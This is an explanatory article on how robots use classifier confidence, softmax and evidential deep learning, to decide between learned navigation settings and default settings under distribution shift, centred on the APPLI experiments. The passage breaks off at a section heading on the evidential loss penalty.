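# Confidence measures for choosing between learned and default behaviour under distribution shift

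## What must be decided before a learned behaviour is used in a new situation?

Many autonomous machines have two kinds of behaviour. A *learned behaviour* is a policy or group of settings that engineers have fitted to data from one kind of situation, where it tends to outperform more general behaviour. The *default behaviour* is the general-purpose alternative, which works tolerably in almost every situation. One way to choose between them is to compute a *confidence*, a numerical estimate of how reliable the system's classification of the situation is. If the confidence is high enough, the system uses the learned behaviour. Otherwise, it *falls back* to the default. The choice is hardest under *distribution shift*, when the situations a system encounters in use differ from those in its training data.

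A hypothetical delivery robot carries parcels around a hospital. Its engineers drove it through corridors and open halls and used those drives to fit two groups of settings. The corridor settings let the robot pass close to walls, and the hall settings allow higher speed and wide turns. For everywhere else it has slow, cautious default settings. The robot then arrives at the landing of a crowded stairwell, where nobody drove it during training. Its laser scanner detects a wall on each side, some legs, and open space straight ahead, where the stairs go down. The robot has to do something, even if it only stops. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) makes the general point that a robot must always choose an action, even when a monitor has flagged one of its learned components as unreliable, so its designers have to supply a fallback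 along with the monitor.

### Training data and shift

The engineers labelled each training scan with its *context*, meaning a kind of situation in which one learned behaviour is suitable. This robot has two contexts, corridor and hall. The *training distribution* is the probability law behind the recordings: how often each kind of scan turns up, and with which label. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, define distribution shift, in essence, as

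P(X, Y | E = training) ≠ P(X, Y | E = use),

where X is the input, Y the label and E the environment that supplies the data. Their illustration is a classifier that learns to recognise chairs and bikes from photographs and then has to label paintings of them.

The inequality can hold for different reasons, which Sinha and colleagues illustrate with a delivery drone. If the drone's vision model learned from daytime images and the drone flies at night, the inputs change but the right answer for each input stays the same (covariate shift). If the company moves to a country with more pedestrians, the frequency of the labels changes (label shift). If the drone's motors wear out, the relation that the model learned no longer holds (concept shift). Worn wheels would also cause concept shift in the hospital robot, and inspecting its laser scans would not reveal it because the corridors would look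 the same.

The stairwell is another case, because the robot's list doesn't include its correct label. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) use the term "semantic shift" for such new classes in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*.

An input is *in-distribution* if it comes from the distribution that produced the training data, and *out-of-distribution* if it does not. This division is nearly clean when the input belongs to a new class, but not when inputs change gradually. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened a standard set of test images in steps and found that a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. Nothing in that series marks the step at which the images left the distribution. Whoever builds a test for unfamiliar inputs therefore has to choose where to draw the line, and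 another researcher could reasonably choose differently.

### Why the classifier must name a context it knows

A *context classifier* takes the current observation and names the context it belongs to. In a neural network the last layer produces one raw score per context, a *logit*, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. It exponentiates each logit z and divides by the total:

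p(k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose the scan from the landing yields a logit of 4 for corridor and 0 for hall. Corridor then receives e⁴ / (e⁴ + e⁰) = 54.6 / 55.6, or about 98%, and hall receives the remaining 2%. This result would be sensible if the robot were in a corridor or a hall, but it is on a landing, and the calculation cannot reflect that because the two shares always add up to 100%. The shares also depend only on the difference between the logits. Logits of (104, 100) and (−6, −10) give the same 98%, so any sign in the raw scores that neither context fits well is lost.

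*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) traces the *closed-set* problem to the assumption, built into most recognition systems, that the designer knows every category in advance. *Open Set Wireless Standard Classification Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) makes the same objection in terms of probability, arguing that dividing each class's score by the total makes sense only if the classes cover every possibility.

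*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) showed that the largest softmax probability tends to be lower for unfamiliar inputs than for correctly classified ones. Even so, a nearly even split, which would trigger the fallback, is uncommon because, as the paper explains, softmax is a smoothed version of a function that gives all the probability to the largest logit. With two contexts, an even split would be 50% each, but a gap of 1 between the logits already gives the larger one 73%, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%.

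Training also doesn't push the network to keep the gap small. Li and colleagues give the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that is shown a picture of an airplane. The network has learned only features that separate cats from dogs, so if the airplane has one of them, the network can confidently label it a dog. Similarly, the landing has walls close on both sides, and that may be the only feature the network learned for telling corridors from halls. To see how often this happens, Li and colleagues tested fourteen image classifiers, with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images. Scores computed from the logits, including the largest softmax probability, let through more than 60% of the unfamiliar images on average.

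*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that confidence can grow far from the training data in a large family of networks, those whose units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. Such a network is piecewise linear. As an input is scaled up, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves, where every logit is a linear function of the scale. Unless the steepest logits have identical slopes, the gap between the top logit and the rest then grows without limit, and the softmax probability of one class approaches 100%. The proof needs inputs that can grow forever, which pixel values and laser ranges cannot, so it has little bearing on this particular landing. It does show that confidence doesn't, in general, have to fade with distance from the training data.

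One of two possible repairs is to improve *calibration*, the agreement between stated confidence and the observed frequency of being right. Engineers often do this by dividing all logits by a constant chosen on familiar data. With a constant of 2, the robot's 98% becomes 88%. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) points out that this can correct the confidence figures for familiar inputs but still leave them high for unfamiliar ones.

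The other fix is to add an extra class for "anything else". Li and colleagues tried this with a classifier that distinguished keyboards from porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Similarly, a robot whose extra class contains only stairwells will probably recognise stairwells as unfamiliar, but may not do the same for loading docks.

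### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Suppose the classifier does return 50% for each context. There are two quite different ways to get there.

The robot may be standing where a corridor widens into a hall. The engineers labelled half of such scans "corridor" and half "hall", and another thousand scans would only confirm the even split. This is *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the outcome, so more data would not remove it. The robot may instead be on the landing, where the split is even because there were no drives there. This is *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and which more data would reduce.

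A single softmax output cannot separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, but comparing predictions from several networks sometimes can. The standard decomposition, which Li and colleagues also set out, starts with the entropy of the averaged prediction (a measure of spread, 1 bit for an even split between two options). The average entropy of the individual predictions counts as aleatoric, and the remainder, which measures how much the predictions differ, counts as epistemic. For example, if two networks each return 50/50 where the corridor widens, the whole bit is aleatoric. If one returns 100% corridor on the landing and the other 100% hall, the average is again 50/50, but the whole bit is epistemic. Evidential deep learning is intended to make this distinction with one network, which outputs an amount of evidence for each class.

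The decomposition can miss unfamiliar situations. If both networks give a 98% probability that the landing is a corridor, it yields very little uncertainty of either kind, even though the landing is still unfamiliar.

The two terms are also less fixed than their definitions suggest. *JUCAL* (2026), which presents a method for calibrating both kinds of uncertainty together, notes that measuring an additional feature can reduce aleatoric uncertainty. For example, a camera that sees the ceiling might show which side of the boundary the robot is on. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) similarly holds that uncertainty is reducible only relative to a stated resource.

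*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) goes further and proves that some uncertainty is not aleatoric, yet survives any quantity of data from the usual source and disappears after one observation of a different sort. Similarly, another year of the robot's corridor scans would teach the engineers nothing new about stairwells, but one supervised visit to a stairwell would teach them a good deal. The claim that more data would reduce the uncertainty therefore holds only for data of the right kind.

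### Three questions behind one number

Before it uses the corridor settings on the landing, the robot needs answers to three questions:

- Is this situation familiar?
- Which known context is it?
- Will the learned behaviour for that context beat the default here?

A softmax probability estimates which known context the situation belongs to, assuming that it belongs to one of them. A system that compares this probability with a threshold and then acts is using it to answer all three questions. The table shows how much the answers can differ across five places in the hospital. Confidence in the table is the larger softmax probability, and the figures are invented.

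| Place | Familiar? | Known context | Confidence | Better settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corridor | Yes | Corridor | 98% | Corridor |
| Corridor with a wet floor | Yes, to the laser | Corridor | 98% | Default |
| Corridor widening into a hall | Yes | Either | 50% | Either learned group |
| Glass footbridge | No | Nearest to corridor | 70% | Corridor |
| Crowded landing | No | Neither | 98% | Default |

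With a threshold of 90%, the robot chooses well in the ordinary corridor and badly in the other four places.

The literature on classifiers that may decline to answer has long distinguished unfamiliar inputs from ambiguous ones. Schuster (2025), in *Abstaining machine learning*, gives the example of a dog-breed classifier, which should abstain on a picture of a cat because no breed fits, and on a dog with the size of a retriever and the coat of another breed because more than one does. Low softmax confidence is a much better signal of the mixed dog than of the cat. Li and colleagues found that photographs containing several labelled objects produce high uncertainty even though they come from the training distribution. Uncertainty scores separated these photographs from unfamiliar images only slightly better than chance. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, shows the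 same overlap for a network trained on handwritten digits and then given pictures of clothing. Its uncertainty was high for some digits and very low for some clothes.

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations would not determine which behaviour to use. Guérin and colleagues simulated such a detector by giving it the true answers. In at least half of their 18 experiments with new classes, it missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, because classifiers also make mistakes on familiar inputs.

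The opposite failure, rejecting inputs the network would handle correctly, can be far larger. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested monitors for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. When they added the mildest of three levels of random noise, the network was still right on 68% of the images. The familiarity monitor, which compared properties such as brightness and saturation with those of the training images, rejected nearly every image. Dario and colleagues find this acceptable because such corruption is rare in practice, but that argument is weaker for a robot in a building where people often move the furniture.

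Both groups ask whether a model's output is correct, but the robot has to choose whether to use learned settings or the default. The corridor settings perform worse than the slower default on the wet floor, even though the classifier labels the context correctly, and better than the default on the footbridge, where no label is strictly right. Where the corridor widens, the classifier does not clearly favour one of two labels, but if both learned groups of settings would outperform the default, it hardly matters which one the robot uses. Accuracy at naming contexts is therefore indirect evidence about which behaviour to choose, and its value depends on how good the default is.

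### Four outcomes, two errors

In each situation, the robot uses either the learned behaviour or the default, and one of the two would work better. Ignoring ties, this gives four possible outcomes.

| | Learned behaviour better here | Default better here |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot uses learned behaviour** | Correct use | Missed fallback |
| **Robot falls back** | Needless fallback | Correct fallback |

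A *needless fallback* means using the default where the learned behaviour would have done better, as on the footbridge. A *missed fallback* means using the learned behaviour where the default would have done better, as on the landing. Raising the threshold makes missed fallbacks less common and needless ones more common, so the right threshold depends on how bad each error is.

The runway study by Dario and colleagues gives an idea of how often monitors choose correctly between a network and the default, if every image the network got wrong is treated as a case for the default. The network erred on 20.2% of ordinary test images. Dario and colleagues then combined three monitors: a check of the aircraft's position against approved operating conditions, the familiarity monitor, and a check of the network's internal activations. Together these caught errors on 9.7% of all images, about half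 the total, and missed errors on 10.5%. They also rejected correct detections on 31.1% of images, about three for every error caught. *Coverage*, the share of cases in which the system does not abstain, was thus about 59%, which Dario and colleagues judge too low for safety-critical use.

They could count these outcomes because every test image was labelled with the right answer. A working robot has no such labels, and it runs only one behaviour in each place, so nobody sees how the other would have done. A missed fallback may be noticed because it causes a collision, but a needless fallback only slows a delivery, which nobody investigates. To count both errors, engineers have to run both behaviours from the same starting point, in simulation or in repeated trials.

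## How did a navigating robot use confidence to choose between learned and default settings?

In *APPLI*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2020) gave a small wheeled robot much the same choice that the hospital robot faces. It had several groups of settings learned from a person's corrections, and one group of default settings for everywhere else. A classifier identified the context, and the robot used the learned settings only when the classifier's confidence was at least 0.8. The researchers also ran the robot on the same courses using only the default settings, so their trials provide some of the side-by-side evidence that a robot at work cannot collect.

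### A planner with adjustable settings

The robot was a Jackal, a four-wheeled vehicle with a top speed of 2 m/s and a laser scanner that measures 720 distances across 270 degrees. One program finds a route to the goal, and another, the *local planner*, chooses the forward speed and turning rate from moment to moment. Wang and colleagues used the Dynamic Window Approach, a local planner with no learned parts. It samples pairs of speeds and turning rates that the robot can reach, predicts where each pair would lead, and picks the one that scores best on distance from obstacles, closeness to the route and progress towards the goal.

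Eight settings control this process, including the top speed, the number of speeds to sample, the weights in the score and the safety margin around obstacles. A wide margin can prevent the robot from passing through a narrow gap, while a low top speed makes it unnecessarily slow in open space. The default settings are a compromise, with a top speed of 0.5 m/s and a margin of 30 cm.

*APPLD* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) had already replaced this compromise with separate settings for each part of a maze. A person drove the robot through the whole maze in 52 seconds, an algorithm divided the recording into four contexts, and an optimiser fitted settings to each. A softmax classifier then identified the context from the sensor readings. It could choose only among those four contexts, with no option to use the default settings, so an unfamiliar place would always get settings fitted to somewhere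 else. APPLI needs less input from the person, who corrects the robot only where the default does badly, and it restores the default as an option.

### From a correction to a group of settings

A person follows the robot while it drives with its default settings. If the planner fails, for example when a collision is imminent, the person must step in, which Wang and colleagues call a type A intervention. If the robot is doing poorly, such as crawling across an open space, the person may choose to step in, which is a type B intervention. In both cases the person takes the robot back to where the trouble began and drives that stretch properly while the robot records its sensor readings and the person's commands.

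Each recording becomes one context, meaning a stretch of ground where the robot needed correcting, so nobody has to list corridors and halls beforehand. One of the researchers intervened four times on the training course. In the two type A places, the planner had found no feasible motion, and the robot was turning on the spot and backing up. In the type B places, the robot had driven too slowly through a fairly open area and entered a narrow corridor unsteadily.

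The next step is *behaviour cloning*, which here means finding settings that make the planner's commands resemble the person's. For intervention i, the learned settings θ_i are

θ_i = argmin_θ Σ [λ_v (v − v_θ)² + λ_ω (ω − ω_θ)²],

where the sum runs over the recorded moments, v and ω are the speed and turning rate that the person commanded, and v_θ and ω_θ are the planner's choices with settings θ. The weights λ determine how much each kind of mismatch counts. A black-box optimiser called CMA-ES tries a batch of candidate settings, checks which come closest and draws the next batch around those. It needs only the planner's outputs, so nobody has to work out how each setting affects them. According to Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *APPL*, an article that brings this family of methods together, the fitting takes less than an hour for each intervention.

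The table gives five of the eight settings. A1 and A2 come from the type A interventions, B1 and B2 from type B.

| Setting | Default | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top forward speed (m/s) | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 1.91 | 0.72 |
| Forward speeds sampled | 6 | 13 | 13 | 10 | 19 |
| Turning rates sampled | 20 | 44 | 31 | 47 | 59 |
| Weight on obstacle distance | 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.62 |
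| Safety margin (m) | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

These settings are specialised, so failing to fall back to the defaults could do harm. A1 leaves a margin of 2 cm, which suits squeezing through a gap at walking pace or less. B1 allows almost four times the default speed and puts the least weight on obstacles, which suits the open area where the person drove fast but would be a poor choice for a cluttered ward.

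### Choosing settings while driving

Wang and colleagues trained the context classifier on the intervention recordings, using evidential deep learning (the next section explains how it produces a confidence). They chose this method over Bayesian networks and ensembles because it needs less memory and computing time. For each observation, the classifier returns a context and a confidence between 0 and 1. They write this confidence as u, which usually stands for uncertainty in evidential deep learning, so a high u in APPLI means high confidence, not high uncertainty.

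The robot then applies a simple rule:

- If the confidence is at least 0.8, the answer is the context that the classifier named.
- If the confidence is below 0.8, the answer is "default".

To avoid switching settings too often, the robot uses the most common choice over a window of recent time steps. For example, if the last five choices were A1, A1, default, A1 and B1, the planner would run with A1. A low-confidence observation therefore counts as one vote for the default and may well be outvoted.

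When the training data consist only of interventions, they contain no examples of the default context. "Default" therefore covers every observation for which confidence is too low, whether the robot is in an ordinary place where the default works well or in a place unlike any it has encountered. Wang and colleagues argue that in the worst case their method reduces to the default planner, "rather than a poorly chosen parameter set". That is true only if confidence drops in unfamiliar places. A classifier that confidently mistook the hospital landing for the open area would give the planner B1, with its top speed of 1.91 m/s.

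### Trials on two obstacle courses

Wang and colleagues drove each version of the system five times on the training course and five times on a course not used for training. If the robot got stuck, they recorded a penalty of 200 seconds. The table shows average times in seconds with standard deviations. For the last column, they added recordings of a person driving through the places where the default already worked well, so that the training data covered the whole course.

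| Course | Default | Type A | Types A and B | Full demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 134.0 ± 60.6 | 77.4 ± 2.8 | 70.6 ± 3.2 | 78.0 ± 2.7 |
| Unseen | 109.2 ± 50.8 | 71.0 ± 0.7 | 59.0 ± 0.7 | 62.0 ± 2.0 |

With both types of intervention, the robot took a little over half as long on each course as it did with the default settings. Some of that gain reflects the size of the penalty for getting stuck. The paper does not state how often the robot got stuck with the default settings, but the averages and standard deviations roughly match two stuck trials in five on the training course and one in five on the unseen course, if the other trials took around 90 and 87 seconds respectively. If so, the learned settings eliminated a failure that affected about three in ten default trials across the two courses, and saved 20 to 30 seconds in the rest.

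More human driving did not help. Wang and colleagues suggest that the person drove more cautiously than the default planner in places where the default already did well, and that behaviour cloning copied this caution.

The unseen course probably involved little distribution shift. *APPL* describes it as "qualitatively similar" to the training course, with similar contexts in a different order. It was still a useful test of whether the robot could recognise familiar kinds of place, since a classifier could have memorised the particular walls of the training course. But the unseen course had no equivalent of the stairwell landing, where every learned context is wrong.

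The physical trials also cannot isolate the contribution of the confidence test. Every learned version used it, so the times reflect the combined effect of the new settings, the classifier and the test. The same limitation applies to a later comparison in *APPLE* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021), which ran APPLI again on a similar pair of courses. On the training course, APPLI took 79.8 seconds and the default took 143.1 seconds. On the unseen course, APPLI took 86.4 seconds and the default took 150.5 seconds.

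### Removing the confidence test

Wang and colleagues studied the test separately in simulation, using BARN, a benchmark of 300 environments with randomly placed obstacles. Some of the environments are mostly open and others are barely passable. The classifier and settings still came from the physical training course, so the shift was larger than on the second course.

The researchers compared seven versions of the system. One was the default planner, and the other six learned from one of three sets of training data, with or without the confidence test. Without the test, the robot always used the learned settings for whichever context the classifier identified. Each version ran 12 times in each environment, for a total of 25,200 runs. If the robot got stuck, the run ended after 50 seconds. For every pair of versions, the researchers counted the environments in which one was significantly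 slower than the other.

| Training data | With the test, compared with default | Without the test, compared with default | Effect of removing the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A only | Faster in 6%, slower in 4% | Faster in 10%, slower in 50% | Slower in 53%, faster in 6% |
| Types A and B | Faster in 44%, slower in 3% | Faster in 47%, slower in 5% | Slower in 6%, faster in 9% |
| Full demonstration | Faster in 33%, slower in 7% | Faster in 40%, slower in 7% | Slower in 10%, faster in 25% |

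With type A interventions only, removing the test clearly hurt performance. The settings table shows that A1 and A2 both limit the robot to about a quarter of a metre per second, half the default's speed, so without a way back to the default it had to cross every open stretch slowly. Xiao and colleagues report that its average time was 31% above the default's without the test and 1% below it with the test. The test prevented nearly all the damage from two narrowly useful groups of settings, but the robot performed only about as well as it would have with the default settings alone.

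With both types of intervention, the confidence test made little difference. Removing it made the robot significantly slower in 6% of environments and significantly faster in 9%. These figures are small, since even two identical versions would differ significantly in about 5% of environments by chance, and they nearly cancel out.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to the wider range of training contexts. A classifier trained on more kinds of place is confident more often, so the test seldom triggers. But the wider range could also make the test less important for another reason. The environments tend to be fairly open at the start and end, and B1 is a learned group for open ground. Once the robot has B1, accepting the classifier's choice of context without checking its confidence no longer forces the robot to move very slowly. The test might then trigger quite often without making much difference,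 because both the learned and default settings would be tolerable.

Neither paper reports how often the robot fell back on its default settings, which we would need to know to tell these explanations apart. The full demonstration provides some indirect evidence, because removing the test there made the robot faster in 25% of environments and slower in 10%. Wang and colleagues group this result with the one for types A and B as showing no significant difference, but the gap is much larger than chance would produce. If the two versions differed only in the test, the test must have changed the robot's choices fairly often, and more often for the worse.

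A likely reason is that the default had become a weak alternative, since it was the second slowest of the seven versions in these environments. When nearly all the learned groups do at least as well as the default, falling back to it tends to lose time even if the classifier's low confidence was justified.

This result also seems to conflict with a remark in *APPLE*, which leaves APPLD out of its comparisons because APPLD "does not generalize well without a confidence-based context predictor". The full-demonstration version without the test, whose contexts a person marked by hand, is otherwise very close to APPLD. This version was faster than the default in 40% of the environments and slower in 7%.

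The ablation compares a confidence test only with never using the default, so the large effect for type A interventions does not show that evidential confidence in particular is a good signal. Wang and colleagues did not test a threshold on softmax probability or a crude rule, such as using the default whenever the nearest wall is far away, and either might have done just as well. They report results for only one confidence threshold, 0.8, which *APPL* describes as "empirically chosen".

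The outcome measure is traversal time, which combines the effects of collisions, stuck runs and slow driving. A run in which the robot crashed because it failed to switch to its default settings would count as long, much like one in which it switched needlessly and drove slowly. The experiment also relies on four interventions by one researcher on one course. Different corrections would have produced different learned settings, and the value of the confidence test evidently depends a great deal on which settings the robot has.

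### When the default is what failed

A needless fallback only slows a delivery in the hospital example, but it can do much more harm in APPLI, because the type A contexts are the ones where the default settings failed.

Suppose the robot returns to the narrow gap that led to A1, but someone has moved a box and the confidence is 0.75. If this lasts long enough to win the vote, the robot switches to its default settings. The planner again finds no feasible motion, and the robot again turns on the spot and backs up. The robot has identified the right context and has the right settings for the gap, but the fallback restores the failure that the person corrected. The same error in the open area that led to B1 would make the robot drive slowly for a few seconds.

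A single threshold gives these two errors the same weight. It would make more sense to require less confidence for A1 than for B1, because A1 is slow and replaces a default that fails, while B1 is fast and replaces a default that is merely slow. However, A1 has a margin of only 2 cm, so using it in the wrong place is also risky.

In some places, neither the learned nor the default settings work well. In *APPL*, different people help the robot in different ways over a sequence of four courses. On the third course, the robot had trouble in a narrow corridor, and a person intervened to teach it new settings. The resulting version of APPLI took 37.0 seconds, against 38.1 for APPLD without the extra context, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Xiao and colleagues suspect that the corridor was so difficult that even the settings fitted to it did not work well. Falling back to the default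 settings would hardly have helped, since they took 56.9 seconds on the same course.

### What later systems did with the test

The next methods in the APPL family do not use the confidence test. *APPLE* can keep the same library of settings, including the default, but a network predicts how a person watching the robot would rate each group of settings in the current situation, and the robot uses the group with the highest predicted rating. The robot therefore compares the default with the other groups on expected performance, which comes closer to testing whether the learned behaviour will do better than the default in that situation. It can choose the default in a familiar place, or reject it in a place where it would fail.

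On the physical courses, APPLE took 75.2 and 83.9 seconds, compared with 79.8 and 86.4 for APPLI, but *APPL* notes that these differences are not statistically significant. On the fourth course of *APPL*'s sequence, a person's ratings cut the time from 88.8 seconds to 76.4, though the ratings came from that same course. The design has no separate signal that the robot is somewhere new, and far from the training data, a predicted rating can be as badly wrong as a context label.

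Xu, Dhamankar and colleagues (2020), in *APPLR*, also removed the library. Their policy learns by trial and error in 250 BARN environments and outputs new settings every two seconds. The default settings are only the starting point. In the later experiments in *APPL*, the policy's average time was 23.2% lower than the default's in the training environments and 14.8% lower in 50 others. It was significantly slower than the default in 4 of those 50, where a reliable fallback would have helped.

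Most recent work on planner settings has likewise improved or broadened training instead of using a fallback. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *DIGIMON* that ordinary training visits difficult places too rarely, so they start more training runs where the robot changes direction abruptly. Lu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Planner Parameter Tuning*, adjust the settings once a second and train the low-level controller alongside, which raised the success rate in simulation from 70% with fixed settings to 98%. In *Adaptive Dynamics Planning for Robot Navigation* (Lu, Mao and colleagues, 2025), the learned policy controls how finely the planner simulates the robot's motion.

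*APPLV*, the newest APPL method, also has no confidence test and no return to default settings. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model pretrained on large numbers of images and texts to output planner settings from an image of the robot's surroundings. They state that earlier APPL methods lose performance even in "qualitatively similar scenarios", the kind of shift that APPLI's second course presented. However, their experiments include APPLR but not APPLI, so they do not contradict APPLI's results.

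In physical trials by Lu and colleagues, APPLR, a learned policy with nothing to fall back on, reached the goal in 1 of 24 trials across four planners and two courses. Settings from an expert's hand-written rules succeeded in 6, and the best version of APPLV in 15. Falling back from APPLR to the rules would have helped a little, but the rules still failed in three-quarters of the trials. The results also depended heavily on the underlying planner. With the Dynamic Window Approach, which APPLI used, even the best version of APPLV succeeded in only one of six trials, which Lu and colleagues attribute to small errors in the robot's estimate of its own position.

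Outside the APPL family, some navigation systems still switch according to a measure of trust. The survey *Learning-Based Motion Planning for Dynamic Environments* (Shen, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes one that uses a learned policy when the positions of nearby people are likely under the training distribution, and a classical planner otherwise. According to the survey, frequent or incorrect switching can make a robot overcautious or cause it to oscillate. *Bridging the Gap* (2024) also keeps a classical planner as the fallback, but trains a supervisor to decide when safety requires it.

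Confidence can also serve as a weight rather than a switch. *HyPlan* (2025), a planner for self-driving cars, uses it to weight a learned estimate of how well a situation will turn out. When confidence is high, the planner can accept the estimate and stop searching further ahead. Otherwise, it keeps searching.

APPLI assumes that the default is the better choice when the robot does not recognise its surroundings. In *Hybrid Classical/RL Local Planner for Ground Robot Navigation* (2024), by contrast, the classical planner follows the route while it is clear, and the learned planner takes over when an unexpected obstacle blocks the way, because the learned planner reacts faster.

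## How does evidential deep learning turn a network's output into a confidence?

APPLI's confidence came from a classifier that used *evidential deep learning*, which Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018) introduced in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*. The method changes only the last layer and the training loss of an ordinary classifier. The last layer outputs an amount of support for each class instead of a share of 100%, and the loss discourages support for wrong classes. A single pass through the network gives both a label and an uncertainty.

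### From raw scores to evidence

The last layer replaces softmax with a function whose output is never negative. Sensoy and colleagues suggest ReLU, which turns negative scores into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The output for class k is its *evidence*, e_k. The remaining quantities are calculated from the evidence and the number of classes, K.

| Quantity | Formula |
|---|---|
| Dirichlet parameter of class k | α_k = e_k + 1 |
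| Sum of the parameters | S = α_1 + … + α_K = total evidence + K |
| Belief in class k | b_k = e_k / S |
| Evidential uncertainty | u = K / S |
| Expected probability of class k | p̂_k = α_k / S |

The beliefs and u add up to 1. With no evidence, every belief is 0 and u is 1. As evidence grows, u shrinks towards 0 without reaching it.

These definitions of belief and uncertainty come from *subjective logic*, which builds on the Dempster–Shafer theory of evidence. Ordinary probability divides a total of 1 among the individual classes, while Dempster–Shafer theory allows part of that total to be assigned to the whole set of classes, to represent "I do not know". The uncertainty u is that part. Subjective logic recovers ordinary probabilities by dividing u equally among the K classes, which gives p̂_k = b_k + u/K = α_k / S.

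Sensoy and colleagues give an example with ten classes. If the belief in one class is 0.8 and the other beliefs are 0, then u is 0.2. S is therefore 10 / 0.2 = 50, and the evidence for the leading class is 0.8 × 50 = 40. The expected probability of that class is 41/50, or 82%.

For the hospital robot, softmax turned each pair of raw scores below (corridor, hall) into the same 98% for corridor, but the evidential formulas give three different results.

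| Raw scores | Evidence | u | Expected probability of corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| (104, 100) | (104, 100) | 0.01 | 51% |
| (4, 0) | (4, 0) | 0.33 | 83% |
| (−6, −10) | (0, 0) | 1.00 | 50% |

A network trained with a different loss would learn different raw scores, so the table compares formulas, not working classifiers. Still, the formula seems to matter a good deal in practice. *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning* (Chen, Gao and Xu, 2024) identifies it as the essential part of the method. In the paper's experiments, replacing softmax probabilities with α_k / S in two ordinary losses improved detection of out-of-distribution inputs by more than 4%.

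### A distribution over probabilities

The α_k are the parameters of a *Dirichlet distribution*, which is a probability distribution over probability vectors. With two contexts, (0.98, 0.02) is one such vector and (0.5, 0.5) is another. The density at a vector p is

D(p | α) = (1 / B(α)) · p_1^(α_1 − 1) · … · p_K^(α_K − 1),

where B(α) is a constant that makes the total come to 1.

If every α_k equals 1, all the exponents are zero, so the density is flat. A 3% chance that the landing is a corridor is then as likely as a 50% or 97% chance. With α = (51, 51), nearly all the density lies close to 50%. The mean is 50% in both cases, but the standard deviation is 29 percentage points for the flat distribution and 5 for the concentrated one. The flat distribution represents the epistemic uncertainty of the stairwell landing, and the concentrated one represents the aleatoric uncertainty of the place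 where a corridor widens into a hall.

These parameters can act as counts. To estimate how often a coin lands heads, one can start from a flat distribution and add 1 to the matching parameter after each toss, so fifty heads and fifty tails give (51, 51). In an evidential network, however, e_k is just the number the network has learned to output for a particular scan, and the formulas above don't require evidence of 50 to correspond to fifty recordings.

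Ordinary classifiers can be described in the same way. *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2018) points out that if α_k is the exponential of the logit z_k, the expected probability α_k / S is exactly the softmax probability. Adding 100 to every logit multiplies every α_k by e^100, which makes the distribution far more concentrated but leaves its mean unchanged. Ordinary training depends only on the mean, so it leaves S undetermined, and making S informative requires a different loss.

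### The training loss

Labels tell the network which class is right, but they do not tell it how much evidence to output. The loss has to teach the amount indirectly. Let y_k be 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. For each training example, Sensoy and colleagues imagine drawing a probability vector p from the network's Dirichlet distribution and take the average squared distance between p and y:

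L = E[ Σ_k (y_k − p_k)² ]

Multiplying out one term of the sum gives y_k² − 2 y_k E[p_k] + E[p_k²]. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so E[p_k²] = p̂_k² + Var(p_k). The first three pieces then combine into a square, and the known variance of a Dirichlet distribution supplies the rest:

L = Σ_k (y_k − p̂_k)² + Σ_k p̂_k (1 − p̂_k) / (S + 1)

The left-hand sum is an error term that measures how far the expected probabilities are from the label, and the right-hand sum is a variance term that shrinks as S grows. Sensoy and colleagues prove that the error term falls when the network adds evidence for the correct class or removes evidence from the strongest wrong class. They also prove that each class's error exceeds its variance, which they take as assurance that fitting the labels has priority.

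Sensoy and colleagues derived two other losses in the same way, using the logarithm of the probability instead of the squared distance. These gave excessively high beliefs and less stable results in their experiments. They therefore chose squared error on empirical grounds and left the theory behind it for later. The uncertainty-estimation library probly implements the squared-error loss in this two-part form.

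The variance term can lower the loss as evidence increases, even when the extra evidence is useless for telling the classes apart. Their claim is therefore too strong when they state that the loss reduces variance by increasing evidence only if this improves the fit. Suppose the robot's classifier sees a corridor and moves from evidence (0, 0) to (4, 4). The expected probability of corridor is 50% before and after, so the error term stays at 0.5, but the variance term drops from 0.167 to 0.045 and the loss falls by the same amount. Chen and colleagues similarly object that the variance term reaches its minimum only with infinite evidence.

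### The penalty on misleading evidence

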